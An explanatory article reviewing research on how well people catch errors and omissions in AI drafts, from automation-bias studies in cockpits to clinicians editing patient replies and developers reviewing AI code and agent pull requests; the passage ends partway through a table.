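# Can people sort good from bad suggestions within a single AI output?

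## What does sorting an AI output involve?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft computer code, replies to patients, legal briefs and research summaries. Usually a person reviews the draft before anyone acts on it. Often the draft is a mixed output, meaning a single AI output that contains both correct and incorrect parts. The reviewer then has to sort it by accepting the correct items and rejecting or correcting the incorrect ones. An item is the smallest part that a reviewer can accept or reject on its own, such as a claim, a line of code or a comment. Hospitals and software companies rely on this sorting to catch the AI system's errors. Researchers studied similar tasks for decades before language models existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

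Here is an invented example. A patient writes that her knee hurts after a weekend in the garden, and an AI system drafts this reply for her doctor to check:

> Thank you for your message. I am sorry that your knee is hurting again. Your x-ray in March showed mild arthritis, which often flares after heavy use. Rest the knee for two or three days. Put ice on it for 15 minutes at a time, with a cloth between the ice and your skin. For the pain, take 1,000 mg of acetaminophen every four hours. Once the pain eases, start gentle stretching again. If the knee becomes hot or very swollen, or if you develop a fever, call us the same day. I can also refer you to a physical therapist. We will look at the knee together at your appointment on the 14th.

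The reply contains one wrong dose and lacks one warning. The dose, 1,000 mg of acetaminophen every four hours, adds up to 6,000 mg a day, and the usual limit for an adult is 4,000 mg. The patient's chart lists warfarin, a blood thinner. Ibuprofen and similar painkillers can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, so a careful doctor would tell her to avoid them, but the reply does not.

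The doctor has different work to do on different parts. The doctor can check the greeting at a glance, but has to check the appointment date against the calendar and the x-ray sentence against the chart. The x-ray sentence contains at least three claims: that there was an x-ray in March, that it showed mild arthritis, and that heavy use makes such arthritis flare. In the acetaminophen sentence, the drug and the size of the single dose are right but the word "four" is wrong, so striking the whole sentence would remove good advice along with the error. The missing warning has no text to strike or correct, so the doctor has to notice that it is absent and write it.

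In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of editing. Clinicians wrote the replies they would ideally send to 300 real patient messages. A language model trained for the purpose then searched the AI draft for the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. Content it found counted as an expected match, and content it didn't find counted as an expected addition. Anything else in the draft was an expected deletion. Drafts from three small models given no special guidance contained 26% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 7% of the draft content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. The other 93% is not necessarily false, because the clinicians wrote only 53 words on average and two good doctors will answer the same message differently. The measure therefore counts differences in taste as well as errors.

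The models had particular trouble asking patients questions, and a missing question is a form of omission. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a real case from the same project. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft contained advice about adjusting her diet to the medication. Her physician replaced that advice with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

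Mixed outputs are common outside medicine too. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the older model GPT-4o averages 6.8 correct claims per response, and 12.9% of its claims are incorrect, which is about one wrong claim per response. For gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, the share was 4.5%, or roughly one wrong claim in every three responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes about 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on deliberately difficult prompts.

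### Three different tasks

"Checking AI output" covers at least three activities, and most of the research is about the simplest.

In a whole-answer judgement, a person accepts or rejects a piece of AI advice as a whole. For example, a system predicts that a borrower will default, and a loan officer agrees or disagrees. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and refused it when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 used novices. The standard terms come from this kind of task. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting right AI advice. Raees and Papangelis stress that neither agreement nor accuracy shows whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will score 90%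 without judging any of the advice.

Choosing among listed items requires more decisions than accepting or rejecting the whole output. For example, an AI code reviewer posts ten comments on a program, and the programmer decides which to act on. There are 1,024 possible combinations of accepted and rejected comments, only one of which is entirely right. But the comments are already separated, so the programmer can judge each one individually.

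Finding faulty spans in continuous text is the task the knee reply sets. Nothing there marks where one item stops and the next starts, so a reader can approve the acetaminophen sentence because the drug is right and never consider the interval as a separate claim. Omissions are worse. A reader with perfect knowledge could verify every word of the draft and still not arrive at the ibuprofen warning, because there is no word to verify. Finding it takes a different question, namely what a good reply to this patient would contain. (A list can be incomplete as well, but there at least the boundaries are clear.)

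This ranking is inferred from the structure of the tasks, and the evidence for it is only indirect. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors in AI-drafted replies, including omissions, into 5 broad domains and 59 specific codes. A physician and an automated checker each labelled the errors in the same 100 drafts. Their labels were identical for 45% of the drafts when compared by domain, but for only 33% when compared by specific code. With a version of the checker that could consult similar past replies, the figures were 56% and 50%. Both versions therefore agreed with the physician more often on the broad kind of fault than on the exact fault. This is weak evidence, because it compares software with a single physician, and finer categories always leave more room to disagree. The physician found faults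 in 57 of the 100 drafts, but that doesn't show how often drafts go wrong, because the researchers had deliberately filled half the sample with drafts that the checker had flagged.

If the ranking is right, findings on how well people judge whole answers may not apply to letters, notes and code. A person may be good at rejecting bad advice and still miss one wrong number in a page of good advice.

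### Automation bias in the cockpit

The oldest relevant experiments come from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with Mark Burdick of NASA, studied people who fly with a computer that is nearly always right. They called the tendency to follow automated advice and neglect evidence against it automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...".

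People using an automated aid can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following an automated instruction without verifying it or despite other evidence, as when a doctor sends "every four hours" to the patient with the sore knee. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when a doctor sends the reply without the ibuprofen warning because the draft had none.

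*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the main experiment in detail. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or when a gauge went into the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but the gauges and the map never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six more.

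Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Blind faith in the aid does not explain this well, because the students thought on average that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time.

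*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports in its abstract that students without an automated aid outperformed students with one. That holds for the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid itself was right on 88 events. The averages imply that the aided students corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but responded incorrectly to about five of the 88 events it got right, so their checking added less than one correct response per 100 events.

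In a follow-up by Skitka, 48 pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and telling people that they must verify made no reliable difference. Only explicit teaching about the two kinds of error helped. It cut the number of false instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of errors of omission.

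Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which pilots did no better than students. The alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Although the pilots had been reminded before the flight that five other indicators of fire were available, virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

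It is debatable how much of this applies to a doctor checking a draft reply. The students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, with one hand on a joystick, while a doctor can take much longer. But the students could also see instruments that were always right, and few readers of AI text have such a reliable check. Alberdi (2009) objects that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe these errors, because it suggests a faulty attitude that training or new procedures should fix, when several other mechanisms may be at work. Here, overreliance means only the acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the cause.

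### Why monitoring is a poor job for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already given reasons to expect such results in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. Much of that work is watching the machine, which people do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

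Her other argument is that a monitor has to know how a process should run to see that it has gone wrong, and people keep that knowledge by using it. The operators of her day had once controlled the process manually and still relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. A company also installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" in having to judge the computer's decisions without a clear standard.

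The point about attention applies only partly. A doctor reading one draft is not watching a dial that rarely moves, though after forty good drafts in an afternoon the difference may be small. The point about knowledge applies fully, and so does some design advice that Bainbridge gives in passing. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. The acetaminophen sentence does not fail obviously, because it has the same grammar and kindly tone as the sentences around it.

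None of this justifies removing the person. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reflection on Bainbridge's paper, describes human variability as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work. The physician who asked about pregnancy is a good example, because asking was better than checking the draft.

### When is checking easier than writing?

The assumption being tested is that a person who reads an AI output before anyone uses it will remove what is wrong. Researchers often rely on this assumption without testing it. For instance, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) evaluated AI replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. It concludes that human review "remains necessary" before anyone sends such a reply, because clinicians' ratings varied and some clinical recommendations raised concerns. That conclusion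 is sensible, but flaws in the drafts show only that somebody or something must catch them. Testing whether a busy clinician does catch them takes a different sort of study, such as the simulation summarised in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, in which 20 physicians edited 18 drafts, four of them with errors.

The assumption is plausible because checking is often easier than producing. Confirming that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes a few seconds, but finding those factors from 8,633 alone takes longer. The same is true of the appointment on the 14th and of much ordinary editing. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth project, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages because making small edits to a draft is easier than starting from nothing.

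The advantage disappears when checking needs the same knowledge as writing. A doctor who knows the daily limit for acetaminophen will spot the wrong dosing interval. A doctor who doesn't know the limit has to look it up, just as they would when writing without the draft, and must first suspect that it needs checking. A patient reading the same text is unlikely to notice the error. The people who would gain most from an AI draft are badly placed to check it because they lack the knowledge to have written it themselves.

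The benefit also disappears when checking a reply takes the same work as writing it. To find the missing ibuprofen warning, the doctor must go through the patient's medications and ask what matters for a painful knee, which is most of the work of writing the reply. Bainbridge cites an early experiment in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. Burdick, a physician, told Dartmouth that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more effort than on writing it from scratch. He guesses that the share must fall below 30% before the benefit is substantial, though both figures are his own estimates.

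*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports a near-universal need for edits in real-world pilots and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises one of the larger deployments, in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. The extra reading time may reflect careful checking or just a longer text. Timings cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither can the sent message if the draft was sound, because a doctor would have sent it unchanged whether or not they had checked it.

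## How is sorting ability measured?

To measure sorting, researchers need outputs that contain errors, and they need to know which items are wrong. Each item then has one of four outcomes: the reviewer accepts or rejects a correct item, or accepts or rejects an incorrect one. Correcting an item counts as rejecting it.

Suppose an AI system posts 20 comments on a program, and 4 of them are wrong. The programmer rejects 2 of the 4 wrong comments and 2 of the 16 correct ones.

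| | Programmer accepts | Programmer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments (16) | 14 | 2 (false alarms) |
| Incorrect comments (4) | 2 (missed errors) | 2 (caught errors) |

The catch rate, c, is the share of incorrect items that the reviewer rejects, here 2 of 4 or 50%. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects, here 2 of 16 or 12.5%. The programmer ends up with 16 accepted comments, 2 of which are wrong, so the error share has fallen from 20% to 12.5% at the price of two good comments. If e is the error share before the review, the error share among the accepted items is

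e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of items that were incorrect and kept, and the denominator is the share that were kept. With the programmer's numbers, this gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70), or 12.5%. When c equals f, the expression equals e. For example, someone who strikes out every fifth comment without reading them will, on average, leave the error share at 20%.

The formula assumes that rejected items are removed. If the programmer had repaired the two errors and kept the two good comments after a second look, 2 of 20 comments would be wrong, or 10%. The formula doesn't cover omissions, so a researcher who wants to count them has to decide beforehand what a complete output contains.

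### Telling right from wrong, and being quick to reject

A catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best one caught 71. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, so that system may be good at distinguishing errors from sound work, or it may just flag nearly everything.

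Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI systems. The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Incorrect items give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reviewer picks a cut-off and rejects whatever lies above it. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two sets:

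d' = z(c) − z(f)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d' of 0 can't tell correct items from incorrect ones. A reviewer who catches 84% of the errors and raises false alarms on 16% of the correct items has a d' of about 2. The programmer's d' is 0 − (−1.15), or 1.15.

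The acceptance threshold is the position of the cut-off:

a = −½ [z(c) + z(f)]

A positive value means the reviewer leans towards accepting, and a negative value towards rejecting. (Textbooks call this quantity c, but here c is the catch rate.) The programmer's threshold is about 0.58.

A stricter colleague might read 200 comments, 40 of them wrong, and reject 35 of the wrong ones and 80 of the 160 correct ones. This colleague's d' is also 1.15, so they are no better at telling good comments from bad, but their threshold is −0.58. Only 5 of the 85 remaining comments are wrong, or about 6%, but half of the correct comments have been thrown away. That trade-off would be reasonable for drug doses but unreasonable for remarks on variable names.

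People's threshold for saying yes can shift while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d' did not differ reliably between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who knew more about such puzzles had better discrimination, but their thresholds were no different. Here d' measures how well people solved the puzzles, which is not quite the same as how well they spotted the AI system's mistakes.

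### The used-car experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how people reacted to the AI advice itself. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing showed photographs, specifications and a verdict that the language model GPT-5.1 had produced in advance. Three automotive experts had set the right answers, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants judged each AI answer as a whole, by following or overriding its overall verdict.

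Sixty people saw only that verdict. Another sixty also saw the model's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a short explanation of each of the three verdicts. Of the other two groups, one saw the extra verdicts and the other saw an explanation. The discrimination, threshold and error-share figures in the table come from applying the formulas above to the published rates.

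| | Verdict only | Three verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden (c) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct advice overridden (f) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Acceptance threshold (a) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Wrong advice among advice followed | 22% | 22% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Discrimination was poor with both displays. It differed between them by 0.07, which is well within chance variation when each group saw only about 240 pieces of wrong advice. The threshold for agreeing differed by 0.25. People who saw the fuller display agreed with the AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved because the system was usually right, but the share of wrong advice among the advice they followed was no lower than in the other group.

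Most of the effect of the extra verdicts came from listings where the photo verdict and the specification verdict agreed. On those listings, showing the separate verdicts led participants to follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict had almost no effect.

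Across all four groups, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials: 20.8% where the advice was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong. An override was therefore about twice as likely to reject correct advice as wrong advice. This was still better than overriding at random, which would have rejected correct advice three times as often as wrong advice, because correct advice was three times as common. Even so, a participant who followed all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups.

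### Judging before and after the advice

Mishra and colleagues did not ask participants for a judgement before showing them the advice. A participant who seemed to follow the advice may therefore have already held the same opinion, in which case the AI system had no influence. Researchers usually address this by having people judge the case alone, showing them the advice and letting them judge again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a procedure like this.

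von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, are a typical case. Their 46 participants read the symptoms of fictitious patients and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw an AI system's diagnosis and could change their own. The researchers scored the changes with two ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues had proposed in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance looks only at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI system was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
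- Relative self-reliance looks only at cases where the person was right at first and the AI system was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person stood firm.

Someone who always knows whom to believe scores 1 on both ratios. The ratios leave out every case in which the person's first judgement and the advice agree because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, nobody can then tell reliance from independent agreement. This reasoning is sound, but the ratios therefore exclude the reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI system and lets the error through. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of their studies, counts that case as overreliance regardless of what the person thought beforehand.

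The before-and-after ratios exclude many cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 whole-answer judgements on skin lesions, fake videos, online reviews and other material. People and AI systems disagreed in only about 33% of cases. The AI advice was wrong in 23% of all cases. In 13% it was wrong and contradicted the person's own judgement, and in the other 10% or so both had made the same mistake. By these rounded figures, the ratios ignore more than two fifths of the wrong advice, and people are least likely to catch these shared mistakes.

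Leaving out cases of agreement also changes how compliant reviewers appear. The people in these datasets adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and rejected 80% of the wrong advice that did. These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a threshold of about −0.63, so these people look stubborn because they rejected most of this advice. The used-car buyers, with thresholds of 0.31 and above, look compliant. The tasks were different, but part of the contrast arises because the used-car figures include all the cases where the buyer and the AI system already agreed.

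The before-and-after method has a more basic problem with mixed outputs. A doctor who wrote a full reply before opening the AI draft would have no use for the draft, and there is no single answer to switch to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people rely on language models in units of varying size, from a word to a whole line of argument. Accept-or-reject measures also can't record cases where a reader accepts a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording acceptance component by component, or measuring how far the final text differs from the draft. They also recommend controlled studies with planted errors. Comparing the final text with the draft takes little effort, but the amount of editing depends on taste as well as on errors, as with the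 clinicians' replies to patient messages.

### Planted errors

Planted or seeded errors are ones that researchers insert on purpose. Because researchers know how many they inserted, they can calculate a catch rate, the share of those errors that people find. In ordinary AI output, researchers know only the errors that somebody has found, so their count leaves out any that everybody missed.

The method is older than language models. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into three accepted papers and sent each paper to more than 400 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. Humans had written the papers, and the reviewers were looking for faults in a long continuous text.

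In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in AI output and had 12 experienced teachers judge it item by item. The teachers first rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with ones at least two points higher or lower on a five-point scale. If clear disagreement counts as a rejection, the teachers rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d' of about 1.13, much higher than the used-car buyers'.

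The catch rate depended heavily on which errors the researchers planted. The teachers caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The overall catch rate would have been lower with subtler errors. The researchers also discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Discarding these made the scoring fairer, but it also removed the kinds of errors that a reviewer would find hardest in ordinary work.

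Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. *Keep calm and carry on* concerns errors that people invented for a test, whereas a language model's own errors tend to fit the text around them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a careful test, though again of software. The researchers prepared a clean copy of each scientific paper, to count false alarms, and three copies with up to four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. They caution that their types of error may not match those in real papers. Such tests should also include deletions, because all seven of the planted errors that none of Litvak's systems caught were omissions.

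The proportion of errors in an experiment also matters, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores that the teachers saw, or 28%, whereas only about 8% of the system's original scores were off by two or more points. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. That pattern suggests that people change their threshold for reporting a target, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues analyse it that way in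 *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). If the same holds for reading text, an experiment in which a quarter of the items are wrong will overstate the share of errors people catch when one item in fifty is wrong.

Researchers can avoid this by hiding a few test cases in ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added breast images to the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. They missed more cancers in this workload than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

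Participants in an experiment usually know that someone is testing them. Dong and colleagues told the teachers that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had tampered with them. An instruction like this could make people more careful than usual. The size of this effect is uncertain, because telling people that they must verify made no reliable difference in Skitka's flight simulator study.

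The answer key can be wrong too. Suppose a reviewer sorts the 20 comments perfectly, but the key marks one good comment as wrong and one wrong comment as good. The perfect reviewer then scores a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. Such errors are a particular risk where the right answer is partly opinion, as with the price of a used car. In the teaching study, a single researcher settled the key after reading the AI system's comments. The teachers' ability to tell planted from correct scores was almost the same under four other keys, built from their own blind ratings. That is reassuring, but experts can also agree on a wrong answer. In a biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI system flagged the mistake.

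## Can programmers sort AI code and review comments?

Programmers can run the code they are checking, which the teachers could not do with a lesson video, so code should be one of the easier places to separate good suggestions from bad. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

Programmers have to find the bugs in AI-written code and decide which AI review comments to act on. Many studies of these tasks measure what programmers accepted, but not whether they were right to accept it. A developer may reject a correct comment because a release is due soon, or apply a wrong one because it sounds sensible.

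### Bugs inside AI-written code

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, gave deliberately buggy code to students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. A student described a small task in words, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a program for it, and the course platform ran hidden tests on the program. The platform showed the student failing programs unchanged, but had the same model insert a bug into passing programs before showing them. In one task, the program was supposed to count the negative numbers in a list, and one buggy version counted each of them twice. The student could then edit the code or write a new prompt. The data cover 917 students, 2,636 sessions (one student working on one task) and 6,071 turns in which a student responded to buggy code.

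When a session opened with a planted bug, students edited the code first in 68% of cases, and 92% of those edits led to a working program without another prompt. When it opened with a program that had failed without a planted bug, they edited first in 45% of cases, and 63% of those edits worked. The planted bugs needed little repair, with the median student changing only four characters.

The 92% repair rate shows that beginners who know a short program is wrong can usually find out where. It doesn't show how often they would notice a bug on their own, because the instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and the platform showed them the failing test. The figure also leaves out the 31% of cases in which the student responded to a planted bug by writing a new prompt. Pădurean and colleagues counted such a prompt as a success if the model's next program was correct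 before the platform planted another bug in it, which a student can achieve without finding any bug. The study also doesn't measure how often students object to correct code, because correct programs passed the tests and gave them no reason to object. Nor do the results show that planted bugs are easier than natural ones, since a planted bug appeared only after the student had described the task well enough to get a correct program.

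Professional reviewers often have to start without that knowledge. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with no tests to run. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI, but people had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so any difference in how they read it came from the label, not the code.

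Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On one 25-line passage, they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%. Many said afterwards that they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the jumps their eyes made between resting points, which get shorter when people read closely, stayed the same length.

It is unknown whether the extra seconds helped, because the researchers planted faults in all four files but deliberately did not score who found them. They cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, though reviewers may also look longer because they have already noticed something odd. In interviews, 12 of the 32 participants said they judged code labelled as AI-written by different criteria, depending on what they thought AI systems get wrong. Those who trusted AI more looked for clumsy style, while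 those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from an AI system than from a colleague, and gave the labelled code little attention unless there was time to spare. An AI label could make such a reviewer less likely to catch a logical error.

Neither study gives the share of issues that professionals catch in AI-written code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) has the closest figure. In 24 reviews without AI help, professional developers found a median of 50% of the issues that researchers had planted in small, human-written programs. The developers knew they were in a study. A busy reviewer probably would not do much better on a long AI-written change, but these experiments did not test that.

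Outside the laboratory, checking is often casual. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts in which scientists described one recent programming task and how they had judged the AI system's code. About 53% mentioned running it, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Running code exposes crashes, but scientists often write programs to find out something they don't yet know, so they can mistake a wrong number for a finding. The scientists' confidence in their checking was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but not reliably to the checks they described. The accounts are recollections of single tasks, and the researchers counted only the checks that people explicitly mentioned, so the real shares are probably somewhat higher.

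### What happens to agents' changes

Much AI-written code now comes from coding agents, which plan and write a change with little supervision and submit it as a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can discuss, revise, merge into the shared code or reject. Public projects on the hosting site GitHub record these steps, so there is plenty of field data on acceptance.

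*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 closed pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people. Projects merged 76.8% of the agents' requests and 82.8% of the people's. Some merged requests may have been revised first, and the study does not directly count how many were merged unchanged. The median agent pull request contained a single commit (one saved set of edits), so at least half show no separate follow-up correction. However, this figure includes rejected requests, and developers can overwrite a commit, which would hide a correction. Pull requests with more commits were less likely to succeed.

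Merge rates depend heavily on which projects are in the sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covered only projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, where maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 agent pull requests, or 61%. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five projects where nearly all the agent requests came from an agent called Devin. Those projects merged 41% of agent requests and 80% of requests from people.

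Some of that last gap may come from strict reviewers catching bad AI code. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's, though projects merged approved requests at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Much of the remaining difference comes from who has permission to merge code. People merged many of their own changes without anyone's approval, so 61% of unapproved human requests were merged, compared with 12% of unapproved agent requests. In one project, crewAI, the same deletion of code was merged under a person's name but stalled under a bot's, so the quality of the deletion cannot explain the different outcomes.

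Rejections are just as hard to interpret, because a request can be rejected without anyone having read the code and found a fault in it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected agent requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the software no longer built or passed its tests.

Many pull requests written by AI agents show no sign that a person read them. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those had comments only from AI agents. That leaves about 30% of all agent pull requests with a human review comment. About a quarter of the human comments were commands to an agent. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so 30% is a lower limit on the share that people read.

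Some developers notice that faults get past them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 27% said they ran into subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Compared with the period before AI-assisted coding, 40% said this happened more often and 26% said less often. About 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Surveys like this one miss faults that no one has noticed.

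*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but ultimately kept only 52% of them. The percentage alone doesn't show whether they had let many poor suggestions through or had accepted rough drafts on purpose and rewritten them.

### Do developers act on the right comments?

GitHub holds millions of real lists of AI review comments like the 20-comment example used earlier.

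*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI review tools using developers' responses to the tools' comments. A language model reads each comment with the edits and replies that followed, and judges whether the developer dealt with the concern raised in the comment. A tool's precision is the share of its comments that developers acted on. This measures acceptance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a comment the developer valued but did not act on counts the same as a wrong one. Most of the team works for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two members work for companies whose tools it ranks.

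Experts rated 150 comments from 11 tools to test whether precision is related to correctness. They called 36 comments accurate, 80 partly accurate and 34 inaccurate. They rated 55 of the comments only partly accurate because a later edit had already fixed the problem, so the problem was real when the tool pointed it out. Adding these 55 to the 36 accurate comments gives 91, or 61%, that identified real issues. Of the other 59, 34 were inaccurate and 25 were partly accurate for other reasons. A developer who applied every comment without thinking would still often change code for a poor reason.

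Across the 11 tools, the experts' accuracy ratings and the precision scores had a rank correlation of 0.69. Developers tended to act on a larger share of a tool's comments when experts rated a larger share of them accurate. This does not show that developers can tell good comments from bad, because the correlation compares tools rather than individual comments.

In a hypothetical case, two tools each post 100 comments. Developers have heard that Tool A is good and Tool B is mediocre, so they act on 80% of A's comments and 50% of B's, chosen at random.

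| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
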